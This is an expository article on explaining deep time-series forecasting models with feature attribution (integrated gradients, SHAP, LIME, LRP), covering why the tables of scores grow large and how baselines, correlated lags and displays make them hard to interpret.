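# Why explanations of deep time-series models are hard to read, and the methods proposed to make them readable

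## What a forecasting network takes in and what an explanation of it returns

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as a city's hourly electricity use. Time-series forecasting means estimating later values from earlier ones. Grid operators use forecasts to decide how much power to generate, and hospitals and retailers use them too. Many forecasters are now deep neural networks, which learn from data how past values relate to future ones instead of following rules written by an engineer. They can be accurate, but nobody can tell from a network's internal numbers why its forecast for six o'clock was high.

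Feature attribution, a common way to explain a forecast, gives each input value a score for how much it raised or lowered the forecast. When a network uses several measured quantities over many past hours to predict several future hours, the result is a large table of scores that itself needs explaining. Much research now tries to shorten or reorganise this table without making it inaccurate.

### The forecaster

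Let C be the number of variables, meaning the separate series that the network reads, such as temperature. Let L be the number of lags, the past time steps that it reads for each variable; lag 1 is the latest observation, lag 2 the one before it. Let H be the number of forecast steps, the future time points that it predicts. The network is then a function from a table of past values to a short list of future ones:

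f : X (C variables × L lags) → ŷ(1), ŷ(2), …, ŷ(H)

*A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists benchmark datasets in which C ranges from 7, for measurements on electricity transformers, to 862, for traffic sensors on freeways around San Francisco. In the survey's general formula, the network predicts all the variables at once. Everything below assumes one target variable; if there are several, it applies to each separately.

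*Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning* (Lim and Zohren, 2020) describes two ways to get H forecasts from a network. An iterative model predicts one step, feeds the prediction back in as if it were an observed value, and repeats, so small errors can accumulate. A direct model produces all H values at once from the available data. The direct model is easier to keep in mind here because each forecast step is another output computed from the same C × L inputs. Some models also take inputs that are known ahead of time. The Transformer (a network that weighs every time step against every other) in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* receives the whole past week and outside information about the coming week. Such inputs only add cells to the table.

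Unlike a forecaster, a classifier reads a whole series and assigns it a class, such as "abnormal heartbeat", and an explanation concerns the score of that one class. Much of the research on explaining time-series models concerns classifiers, as Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020) complained in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*. Other models produce an output at every time step of the input. *Occlusion-Based Explanations in Deep Recurrent Models for Biomedical Signals* pairs each set of input signals with a target series of the same length, so each output corresponds to the input at the same moment. A forecaster's H outputs all come after its last input, and all are computed from the same window. An explanation method's success with either of the other two kinds of model is therefore only indirect evidence of how well it works on forecasters.

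### Attribution and the baseline

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of contributions, one for each input, relative to a baseline input. A forecaster's inputs form a table, so the contributions do too. Ozyegen and colleagues write them as a matrix with one entry per variable and lag, for one forecast step at a time. A heatmap of this matrix is an attribution map. Their example, from the sales records of the Rossmann drugstore chain, has ten variables down the side and thirty days along the bottom, with yellow for values that raised the sales forecast and blue for values that lowered it. They conclude from the map that the number of customers mattered most to that prediction.

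In practice, the table comes from an ordinary software call. The documentation for Nixtla's forecasting library shows a function that returns both the forecasts and a set of attribution scores, and its worked example requests scores for every forecast step. The attribution methods are post-hoc, which means they are applied to a network after training and leave it unchanged.

An input's contribution to a forecast has to be measured against a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame an event on a cause, they implicitly compare the event with what would have happened without the cause. Most networks cannot accept an empty cell in the input table, so the method fills the cell with a reference value, such as zero or the average of the series, and treats that value as absence. Most attribution methods then aim for scores that add up to the difference between the actual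 forecast and the forecast at the baseline.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how the choice of baseline affects the scores, using a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁ · x₂, with both inputs equal to 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), each input scores ½, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Against a baseline of (1, 0), the first input scores 0 and the second scores 1. Both sets of scores are correct for the same model and output, but they explain different changes. The first set divides the change in output from (0, 0) to (1, 1) between the inputs, while the second does so for the change from (1, 0) to (1, 1), where only the second input changes.

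A black image is a fairly natural baseline for pictures. Forecasting has no equally convenient baseline, because a temperature of zero, for example, is a real reading that indicates cold weather.

### Four ways to compute the scores

The formulas below cover one forecast step at a time, so f is a single number. The index i runs over all n = C × L inputs, xᵢ is the actual value of input i, and x′ᵢ is its baseline value.

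The obvious starting point is the gradient: how fast does the forecast change when one input changes slightly? It fails in simple cases. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 accounts for the entire output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient over the whole journey from the baseline:

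IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The score is the input's distance from its baseline times the average slope of the forecast along the straight line between the two. In the example, the distance is 2 and the average slope is ½, so the score is 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Approximating the integral takes little compute, because 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough.

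Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here each input is a player and the payoff v(S) is the forecast when only the inputs in the set S are present:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The score is the average change in the forecast when input i joins, over all the orders in which the inputs could join. Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned this into the widely used method SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They define v(S) as the expected forecast given only the inputs in S, and usually estimate it by filling in the missing inputs from other data as if all inputs were independent. They also prove that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only scores that meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never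 falls when a change to the model increases that input's contribution or leaves it the same. The number of sets in the exact sum doubles with every added input, so software samples some of them and estimates the rest by regression.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. One example is the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give x₁ and x₂ ½ each, because the output rises from 0 to 1 only once both have changed from their baseline values, and each is the last to change in half of the orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that the preference between the two methods is "somewhat subjective". I think it has to be, unless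 we also specify what the scores are for.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, replaces the network near one input with a formula simple enough to read. It makes many altered copies z of the input by switching parts of it off, runs the network on each, and looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ over copies z of π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

Here π(z) is larger for copies close to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The scores are the coefficients of a linear formula that approximates the network near one input. In the original LIME experiments, on text and image classifiers, the penalty is a hard limit on the number of nonzero coefficients, so LIME had a way to keep explanations short from the beginning. However, the scores need not add up to the output. Lundberg and Lee show that one choice of π, with no penalty, makes the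 regression return Shapley values, and that LIME's usual choice does not.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced for image classifiers, works backwards through the network. If neuron i sends its activation aᵢ to neuron j through a connection of weight wᵢⱼ, the basic rule is

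Rᵢ = Σ over j of [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σ over k of aₖwₖⱼ ] × Rⱼ

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the forecast to the inputs, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to what they fed into it. No relevance is lost along the way, so the input scores add up to the output. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) extends LRP to LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one step at a time. Lundberg and Lee treat LRP as a method whose baseline is zero throughout the network, though it appears to have none. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP depends on a network's internal structure, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores.

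### A forecast with twelve scores

These disagreements disappear for a linear forecaster, so it is a good example of what a table of scores contains. Suppose a linear model predicts electricity demand, in megawatts, for the next two hours. Its inputs are demand and temperature at three hourly lags, so C = 2, L = 3 and H = 2. The baseline is a demand of 100 megawatts and a temperature of 20 °C at every lag, for which the model forecasts 100 megawatts in both hours. The actual readings are somewhat higher than the baseline.

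| Input | Reading | Deviation from baseline | Weight, step 1 | Score, step 1 | Weight, step 2 | Score, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, lag 1 | 110 | +10 | 0.6 | +6 | 0.3 | +3 |
| Demand, lag 2 | 105 | +5 | 0.4 | +2 | 0.4 | +2 |
| Demand, lag 3 | 105 | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | +1 |
| Temperature, lag 1 | 22 | +2 | 1.5 | +3 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Temperature, lag 2 | 22 | +2 | −1.5 | −3 | 0.5 | +1 |
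| Temperature, lag 3 | 22 | +2 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Sum of scores | | | | +9 | | +5 |
| Forecast | | | | 109 | | 105 |

The scores follow from the form of the model. For each forecast step h, the forecast is a constant b plus the sum of weight times reading:

ŷ(h) = b(h) + Σ wᵢ(h) xᵢ

The same equation holds at the baseline, with x′ᵢ in place of xᵢ and 100 on the left. Subtracting one from the other removes the constant:

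ŷ(h) − 100 = Σ wᵢ(h) (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

So each input's contribution to the difference from 100 is its weight times its deviation from its baseline. The latest demand reading was 10 megawatts above its baseline and has a weight of 0.6 at step 1, so it contributes +6.

All four methods produce these numbers, given the same baseline. The slope of a linear model is the same everywhere, so the integral in integrated gradients equals the weight. An input adds the same amount whichever inputs joined before it, so its Shapley value is that amount. LIME without its penalty fits a linear formula to a model that is already linear, so it reproduces the model exactly. LRP gives the same numbers if it starts from the departure of 9 megawatts and works with deviations from the baseline. With raw readings, its baseline would be zero, and the latest temperature would contribute 1.5 × 22 = 33 instead of the 3 in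 the table.

For a linear model, Lundberg and Lee give SHAP scores that use each input's average as its baseline. They give the constant b as the starting value to which the scores are added, but this is correct only if every input averages zero. In general, the starting value is the forecast when every input is at its average, which is 100 in the demand example.

A deep network has no fixed weights of this kind. *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems* (Barić and Horvatić, 2025) presents a network that is close to a linear model. It computes its one-step forecast as a sum of readings, each multiplied by a coefficient, but it computes new coefficients for every input window. The four methods exist because an ordinary deep forecaster doesn't produce such a sum.

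### One forecast or the whole model

The twelve scores are a local explanation because they concern the forecasts made from one window of readings, whereas a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general. *WinTSR* (2024) makes much the same distinction between a specific instance and the logic of the entire model. Neither kind can replace the other, because an input can matter a great deal on one afternoon and very little over a year. Ribeiro and colleagues noted the same of features in general.

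Local explanations are usually combined into a global one by averaging. Ozyegen and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over many samples. In a linear model whose baseline is the average of the data, however, each input's signed scores average exactly zero over those data, because its deviations from the baseline do, so every input would look useless. To avoid this, one has to take the absolute values of the scores before averaging them. *Towards Automated Model Selection for Wind Speed and Solar Irradiance Forecasting* describes its global measure as the absolute value of the mean SHAP score. Read literally, this is the wrong order, since it averages the scores before removing their signs.

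Ribeiro and colleagues instead selected a few representative predictions and showed each with its local explanation. This preserves the signs of the attributions and the circumstances of each prediction, but leaves the reader to generalise from the examples.

### Explaining the explanations

Suppose the grid operator in the example asks whether the warm weather raised the forecast. Every entry in the table is correct, but the entries don't give a clear answer. The temperature scores at step 1 are +3, −3 and +1, which add up to +1 and suggest that warmth hardly mattered. But without their signs, they account for 7 of the 15 megawatts of movement in that column, which suggests that temperature mattered nearly as much as demand. The latest temperature reading, 22 °C, also raises the forecast for the next hour by 3 and lowers the forecast for the hour after by 3. The table doesn't show whether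 this difference reflects how people use air conditioning or is an accident of how the weights came out in training.

The scores are correct by the method's own rules, but the reader still has to work out what they mean. This is the problem of explaining the explanations, a descriptive phrase with no established author in time-series work. *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (2022) uses nearly the same words for a different problem, which is that if a second neural network produces the scores, someone may have to explain that network too.

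This difficulty is well known. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, no user can reasonably be expected to understand it, even if they can inspect every weight. *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (2021) notes that, for time series, one can calculate attributions for complex models, but they are often hard to interpret without a visualisation or a more abstract summary.

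Even small explanations can be hard to read. In *AICHRONOLENS*, Fernández Pérez, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM to forecast the next value of a single variable, mobile-network traffic, from the last 20 readings, so each explanation had only 20 scores. They computed LRP scores across the test data and sorted the score patterns into four clusters. Within each cluster, similar score patterns came from very different traffic curves, and the same happened with SHAP. They conclude that either the explanation methods miss what is characteristic of the model or the model is inadequate for the task.

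A less alarming possibility is that different curves can properly produce similar scores, because a score depends on the distance from the baseline and on how the network responds at that point, and neither is visible in the raw curve. The clustering also stretches and compresses time when it compares patterns, so it may group patterns that peak at different lags. An engineer with only the twenty scores could not tell which of these accounts was true.

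## How variables, lags and forecast steps multiply the number of scores

The grid operator's table had only twelve scores because the model was tiny. With one score per input value, a single forecast step takes C × L scores, and all H steps take C × L × H. Many networks also forecast all their variables at once. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, define a multivariate forecaster this way, as a function from L × C past values to H × C future ones. Each of the C forecast variables then needs its own C × L × H scores, and the total becomes

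C × C × L × H

Doubling the lags or the forecast steps doubles this number. Doubling the variables quadruples it.

### Worked counts

| Model | C | L | H | One output | One forecast variable | All variables forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand example | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Wind-power network | 7 | 48 | 24 | 336 | 8,064 | (forecasts power only) |
| Traffic benchmark | 862 | 96 | 720 | 82,752 | 59,581,440 | 51,359,201,280 |

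The wind-power network comes from Southam, Fan and Li (2026), in *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP*. It forecasts a site's output for the next 24 hours from the past 48. Their results discuss seven inputs: power, wind speed, wind direction, temperature, hour, month and the identity of the site. They explained 300 forecasts, which produced about 2.4 million scores. The count of seven treats the site's identity as one input, but the network turns it into nine numbers, and the researchers had to add up the gradients of those nine to get one score.

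Southam and colleagues then cut the table down. For the plots of how inputs interact, they added the scores over all 24 forecast steps and kept only the latest ten or so hours. For the plots by month and time of day, they kept only the latest hour. Dropping earlier hours was reasonable because their scores were negligible for every input except the site. But adding over forecast steps hides one of their more interesting findings, which is that the latest power reading mattered for only the first seven steps and the site mattered most after that. A separate heatmap with forecast steps along one axis showed this. They conclude that turning the scores into useful insight still takes substantial expertise in wind power.

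The traffic row uses standard sizes. *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) lists an input of 96 steps and forecasts of up to 720 steps for this dataset. Explaining the forecasts from one window of readings takes 51 billion scores, and the test set has 3,509 windows.

Long inputs can produce a large table even with one variable. Chronos-2 is a foundation model, trained on many series so that it can forecast new ones without retraining. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model handles up to 8,192 past steps and predicts up to 1,024 future steps at once. At those limits, the table for a single variable forecast from its own past has 8,388,608 scores.

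These counts are upper limits, because some scores may be zero by construction. Ansari and colleagues note that most existing foundation models treat each series in isolation. In such a model, one sensor's past cannot affect another sensor's forecast, so only C × L × H of the scores can differ from zero. Chronos-2 was built to use relations between series, so the other scores can also be nonzero. It also predicts a set of quantiles (values that the outcome should stay below with a given probability) instead of a single number, and each quantile is a separate output to explain.

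Hardly anyone computes the whole table for a model of this kind. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) explains Chronos-2 and three similar models by splitting the target's past into four blocks and treating each additional variable as one group. With two additional variables, this gives six scores per forecast step. The study then adds the four blocks' scores together, so the reader gets three scores.

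The amount of computation also grows, in a way that depends on the method. One gradient evaluation covers every input but only one output. The traffic network has 862 × 720 = 620,640 outputs, so integrated gradients with 20 evaluations per output would need 12.4 million evaluations for one window. A method that replaces one input at a time gets every output from each run of the network, but it needs 82,752 runs, one for each input.

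### What a forecasting library returns

When set to explain every forecast step, Nixtla's function returns a separate array of scores for each kind of input, and together the arrays contain more than C × L × H scores. Each past value of the target gets two scores, one for the value and one for whether it was available. A variable known in advance, such as a trend, gets a score for each of its L past and H future values. A fixed label, such as the name of the airline, gets one score per forecast step.

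The tutorial's example has one input of each kind plus one further historical variable. Suppose that L is 24 and H is 12. The target's past then has 12 × 24 × 2 = 576 scores, the trend 12 × 36 = 432, the historical variable 288 and the label 12. That makes 1,308 scores for one series of monthly passenger numbers. If the user also wants explanations of the upper and lower bounds of the forecast, the number triples. For networks that forecast several series together, the arrays gain another dimension, which records how much each input series contributed to each output series. (The tutorial's introduction limits the function to univariate models, but a later part demonstrates it on a multivariate one.)

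Nixtla's first plot covers one forecast step of one series. It starts from a baseline forecast of 396.092 and adds a bar for each feature at each time step to reach the actual forecast of 412.804. Nixtla notes that such plots can be crowded, and offers a cleaner one that sums the scores for each type of feature over all time steps. The total is still right, but the plot no longer shows how each time step contributed, and positive and negative scores cancel, as the temperature scores did in the electricity example.

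### A week in intensive care

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) examines a network that makes a prediction at every time step of a long record. The network, a small transformer, estimates every five minutes whether circulatory failure will begin in the next 12 hours. The paper defines circulatory failure as high blood lactate together with either low blood pressure or a drug to support it. The network is a classifier, not a forecaster, but its scores are counted in the same way.

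The record has 231 variables and 2,016 time steps covering seven days, so one map has 231 × 2,016 = 465,696 scores. Each of the 2,016 predictions has its own map, which brings the full set for one class to 938,843,136 scores. The network has about 28,600 parameters, so even a single map has about sixteen times as many scores as the network has parameters.

Yadav and Subbian applied 14 methods, with outputs of three shapes:

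| Methods | Shape of the output for one stay | Scores for one class |
|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP, DeepLift, DeepLiftSHAP, integrated gradients, sequential integrated gradients, occlusion, augmented occlusion, feature ablation, feature permutation | prediction steps × input steps × variables × classes | 938,843,136 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 1 × input steps × variables × classes | 465,696 |
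| RETAIN, FIT, DynaMask, ExtremalMask | input steps × variables | 465,696 |

The first five methods in the top row use gradients or similar backward calculations, and the other four alter the inputs and measure how the output changes. The methods in the two lower rows produce far fewer scores because they give each input value one score for the whole stay. These scores therefore don't show how much an input value affected a particular prediction.

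For the nine methods with the largest output, Yadav and Subbian compared the maps for two neighbouring predictions while a patient was in circulatory failure (steps 199 and 200 for one patient, 1,099 and 1,100 for the other). The maps differed sharply within each pair. Yadav and Subbian count this as a failure of the methods, because a patient's condition should hardly change in the five minutes between predictions. In the gradient maps, most of the weight was also on the current time step and almost none on the past, which makes them of little use for finding early warning signs. Yadav and Subbian leave open whether to combine the maps by averaging them, merging them in a rolling window or some other method.

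The methods that return a single map had other problems. Temporal integrated gradients concentrated its scores on one or two variables, and those scores stayed at much the same level all week. The scores from FIT, which measures how far each reading shifts the predicted probabilities, jumped abruptly. RETAIN, a network that learns its own importance weights, gave high scores mainly after the failure had begun. Yadav and Subbian favour DynaMask and ExtremalMask, which learn a mask over the inputs.

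The count is simple arithmetic, but the claim that the methods are at fault has much weaker support. The maps come from two patients, whom the authors selected because their records were complete and contained more than one period of failure. For several methods, the paper shows only one of the two patients. The authors judged the differences by eye and reported no measure of them. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes one, an index based on how much the scores change, on average, from one step to the next. Under this index, an abrupt change is a bad sign only if no event in the inputs accompanies it.

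Neighbouring maps may differ partly because of how they are aligned. If a network relies mainly on the latest reading, the map for step 199 is bright in column 199 and the map for step 200 is bright in column 200. The two maps differ in their most important cells when compared by clock time, but they could be identical when compared by lag. Averaging a hundred such maps by clock time gives a faint band a hundred columns wide, which shows how much each reading mattered when it was new. If the maps are averaged by lag instead, the result is one bright column, which shows that the network relies on its latest input.

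Any difference that remained after alignment could still come from the network. In a linear model, the scores at a given lag change only as much as the readings do. If the readings are smooth and the scores jump, the network may be responding very differently to two similar inputs, and a faithful explanation should show that. *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the prediction task, treats the label as invalid whenever the patient is already in failure. If Yadav and Subbian kept that rule, as their description of the task implies, then all four steps they examined lie in periods for which the network had no valid labels to learn from, and its behaviour there could be erratic for reasons unrelated to attribution. Running the same methods on a linear model trained on the same records would be a useful control.

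The map may also be empty for earlier hours because the network makes little use of them. Yèche and colleagues found that a decision-tree model given only the current readings predicted circulatory failure better than every deep network they tried, although the networks had the whole history. Two of the networks did no worse when that history was shortened. Their data preparation also copies each measurement forward until the next one arrives, so the latest column may contain a laboratory result from hours ago. A map that highlights only that column can therefore be accurate if the network uses nothing else. Yadav and Subbian's networks were different, so this explanation is only a possibility. Still, Southam and colleagues found much the same concentration on the latest hour in a true forecasting model.

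Some of the maps from occlusion, ablation and permutation gave nonzero scores to readings taken *after* the prediction. Yadav and Subbian call this a common characteristic of such methods, but it points to a fault. They describe their network as strictly causal, meaning that no prediction depends on later readings. Altering a later reading in such a network leaves the prediction unchanged, so its score has to be zero, and about half of the 939 million scores should therefore be zero. Either the code mixed up the outputs of different time steps, or the network was not strictly causal. The second is conceivable because the network groups consecutive readings into segments, and a prediction might depend on later readings in its own segment. Such a leak would also make the network look better than it is, and it scored 68 on one standard measure of accuracy, against 35 for the transformer it replaced.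 These are reasons to check the published code before relying on any of the maps.

*AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (2026), on monitoring in data centres, describes another option, a method named Delta-XAI that attributes the *change* between two neighbouring predictions to the inputs. An engineer who wants to know why the risk has just risen can then read one map instead of comparing two. A system that predicts all day still produces a steady stream of these maps, and AdaptiveDeltaXAI is mainly a way of deciding when a new one is worth computing.

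### What a display can show

An attribution map uses one axis of a heatmap for variables and the other for lags, which leaves no axis for the forecast step. A forecast of H steps needs H heatmaps, or a single heatmap that adds up or leaves out some of the scores. Southam and colleagues drew two heatmaps for the same forecast, one with lags on the horizontal axis and one with forecast steps, so neither can show which past hour mattered for which future hour.

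Scores and readings are hard to show together even within one map. *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, a 2021 review by Udo Schlegel and Daniel Keim, compares the attempts, most of them for classifiers. A plain heatmap makes patterns in the scores stand out but omits the readings, and without them even experts in the field may struggle to explain the patterns. Some researchers drew the series as coloured circles, and the later circles covered the earlier ones. Others coloured the line itself, which can make it nearly invisible where the scores are low. Putting the colour behind the line keeps both visible, though the line is small and the heatmap large. A separate line plot for the scores makes them easier to compare with each other, but the reader then has to find the matching moment in the other plot.

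Two alternatives fare better in the review. One surrounds the line with a "pipe" that widens and changes colour where scores are high, so that modest scores remain visible. The other, designed for forecasts, stacks bars above and below the forecast line to show each variable's contribution. It works well with several variables and also lets readers compare two models. Better drawing does not solve every problem. Schlegel and Keim point out that high scores often sit right next to low ones, which puzzles both experts and laypeople because they expect a network to respond to patterns, not isolated moments.

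All of these designs suit a handful of series. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020), attribution maps lose their simplicity at hundreds or thousands of series. The most compact display possible uses one pixel per number. Schlegel and Keim built one in *Interactive dense pixel visualizations for time series and model attribution explanations* (2024). Each row holds one series, followed by the network's internal activations and the scores, and a clustering algorithm places similar rows together. They demonstrated it on a classifier that reads a single variable. A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, so one of Yadav and Subbian's maps would fit easily. The full set of maps for one patient would fill 113 screens, and the scores for the traffic forecasts from a single window would fill about 6,200.

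## Why single scores in a time series can mislead

An attribution map is hard to interpret even one cell at a time. A score may depend on which of two nearly identical readings the network used, or on the artificial value that the method substituted for the real reading. Some evidence, such as a rhythm, exists only across several readings. Some methods also find the right time but attribute the importance to the wrong variable.

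### Neighbouring lags can trade credit

Let x₁ be the reading at lag 1 and x₂ the reading at lag 2 in a series that barely changes from one step to the next. Because x₁ and x₂ are almost equal, the three forecasters in the table all predict about 4x₁. The table shows the scores when both readings are 1 above their baseline.

| Forecaster | Score, lag 1 | Score, lag 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x₁ | +4 | 0 | +4 |
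| 2x₁ + 2x₂ | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| 6x₁ − 2x₂ | +6 | −2 | +4 |

Every score is correct for its own formula. But someone looking at the first row would conclude that only the latest reading matters, while someone looking at the last row would conclude that the earlier reading lowered the forecast.

These formulas fit the training data almost equally well. The first two forecasts differ by 2(x₁ − x₂), which is close to zero, so which one the network learns can depend on how the engineer trained it. A penalty on squared weights, a common guard against overfitting, favours the even split, because 2² + 2² is 8 and 4² is 16. A penalty on absolute weights is 4 for both, so it favours neither. The split of credit may therefore reflect training choices more than any fact about electricity or patients.

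The sum of the scores over neighbouring lags is much more stable than the individual scores. In the grid operator's table, the temperature was 22 °C at all three lags and the scores were +3, −3 and +1. If temperature usually changes slowly, the data determine the total of +1 far more firmly than the three separate scores. Adding the scores loses detail, but some of that detail is unreliable.

The formulas behave differently when the series jumps. The first formula's output immediately changes by four times the jump. The second's changes by only twice the jump until the next step, and the third's overshoots, changing by six times the jump. An engineer concerned about sudden changes can test the network on a window that contains one.

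### A removed reading needs a substitute

The baseline value that replaces a removed reading is typically zero, an average, or a reading from another window. Any of these can be an ordinary value on its own and still produce a series that could never occur.

Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 1 and neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.99. The typical difference between neighbours is then √(2 − 2 × 0.99), or about 0.14. If a random reading from another window replaces one of them, the typical difference becomes √2, or about 1.41. The altered series then has a jump ten times the normal size, and the score includes the network's response to that jump. This does no harm in a linear model, because the weights are the same for every input. A deep network may respond to such a series in ways unrelated to its behaviour on real data.

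An altered input is on-manifold if it still looks like real data and off-manifold if it doesn't. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) describes the inputs that standard SHAP creates as splices that generally lie far from the data. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census records, where the method can combine "never married" with "husband".

The choice of substitutes comes down to two definitions of v(S), the payoff when only the inputs in S are present:

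- Marginal replacement: v(S) is the average forecast when the missing values come from the data at large, whatever the remaining inputs are.
- Conditional replacement: v(S) is the average forecast when the missing values come only from cases that match the remaining inputs.

Conditional replacement avoids impossible combinations, but it also changes what the score means. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) tests this with a model that returns its first input, x₁, and ignores the second. Let both inputs be normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. If only x₂ is present, the expected value of x₁ is ρx₂, so v({2}) = ρx₂ although the model never uses x₂. The Shapley values are then

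φ₁ = x₁ − ρx₂/2

φ₂ = ρx₂/2

With both inputs equal to 1 and ρ at 0.99, the scores are 0.505 and 0.495, so the input the model ignores gets almost half the credit. Marginal replacement gives scores of 1 and 0.

The same calculation applies to lags. When two lags have a correlation of 0.99, conditional replacement gives them scores of 2.02 and 1.98 for the model 4x₁, and 2 and 2 for the model 2x₁ + 2x₂. The two models make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same explanation, which may be what a planner wants when asking which hours carry information about demand. Marginal replacement gives scores of 4 and 0 for the first model, and 2 and 2 for the second. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the latest reading is faulty needs these marginal scores.

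Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither marginal nor conditional scores are right in general. In their tests, one worked better for credit-risk models and the other for biological discovery. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends marginal scores for debugging, because they can show whether a model depends on body-mass index or on weight, even though the two are closely related.

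Both options have drawbacks. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots the points at which marginal replacement evaluates a model with two correlated inputs, and many lie well outside the training data. Conditional replacement avoids such points but needs a good estimate of how all the inputs depend on each other, which is hard to get for a table with thousands of cells. Some newer methods generate the replacement values. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* compromises by keeping the marginal approach but restricting it to a region near the data. When inputs have a correlation of 0.99, as neighbouring lags often do, that region is so narrow that the method behaves much like conditional replacement.

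### Forecasters that can do without an input

Another option is to train a network that needs no substitute values. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* does this with SHAPformer, a model that forecasts a week of hourly electricity load from the week before. SHAPformer leaves out a whole group of inputs by blocking attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs its inputs, so the group's values never enter the calculation. Groups are also left out during training, so the model learns to forecast without them.

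The load model has 13 groups, one for each of the seven past days and one for each additional variable. Each added group doubles the number of possible subsets, so 13 groups give 2¹³ = 8,192, few enough to evaluate them all and compute exact Shapley values for the groups.

The researchers compared SHAPformer with an ordinary transformer explained with three sampling methods. They measured errors on artificial data, where they could compute the right answer from the formula that generated the series, and running times on German grid data.

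| Method | Error in overall importance (percentage points) | Error in single explanations | Seconds per explanation, load data |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 11.09 | 0.063 | 137 |
| PermutationSHAP | 7.98 | 0.056 | 484 |
| WindowSHAP | 5.41 | 0.049 | 3.5 |
| SHAPformer | 1.64 | 0.016 | 0.6 |

WindowSHAP scores the same kind of groups as SHAPformer but replaces removed values with sampled ones. Grouping therefore accounts for much of the gain in speed, and the remaining difference in error is consistent with unrealistic substitutes distorting scores. The test can't prove that they do, because the two methods explain different networks. The right answers also describe the data rather than either network, so even a perfectly faithful explanation would be rated poorly if its network had learned the wrong pattern.

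SHAPformer's forecasts were about as accurate as the ordinary transformer's, with typical errors of 266 and 263 megawatts. Training it took about 3.5 hours instead of 16 minutes. The method also can't explain a forecasting model already in use without retraining it.

It also doesn't settle how correlated inputs should share credit. A network that learns to forecast from whichever inputs remain learns roughly the conditional version of v(S). Across five training runs of the load model, SHAPformer's importance values varied with a standard deviation of 1.60 percentage points, against 0.40 for WindowSHAP. Some of that variation may come from credit moving between correlated inputs, though the paper doesn't test this.

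### Evidence with no place in time

Suppose a forecaster adds the latest change to the latest reading, so it computes x₁ + (x₁ − x₂), or 2x₁ − x₂. If the latest reading is 110, the one before it is 105, and the baseline for both is 100, it forecasts 115. The scores are +20 for lag 1 and −5 for lag 2. A reader would conclude that demand two hours ago lowered the forecast, although it was above its baseline. A better explanation is that the level added 10 and the upward trend added 5. Neither score shows the trend, because the trend is a relation between the two readings.

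The scores for a rhythm are spread over even more time steps. If a model outputs the strength of one frequency in the series, and its input is a pure wave a·cos(ωt) at that frequency, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give each time step a score proportional to cos²(ωt). A map of these scores has a bright stripe at every peak and trough. The scores are correct and add up to the output, but a reader might well conclude that the network responds to extreme values rather than to the frequency.

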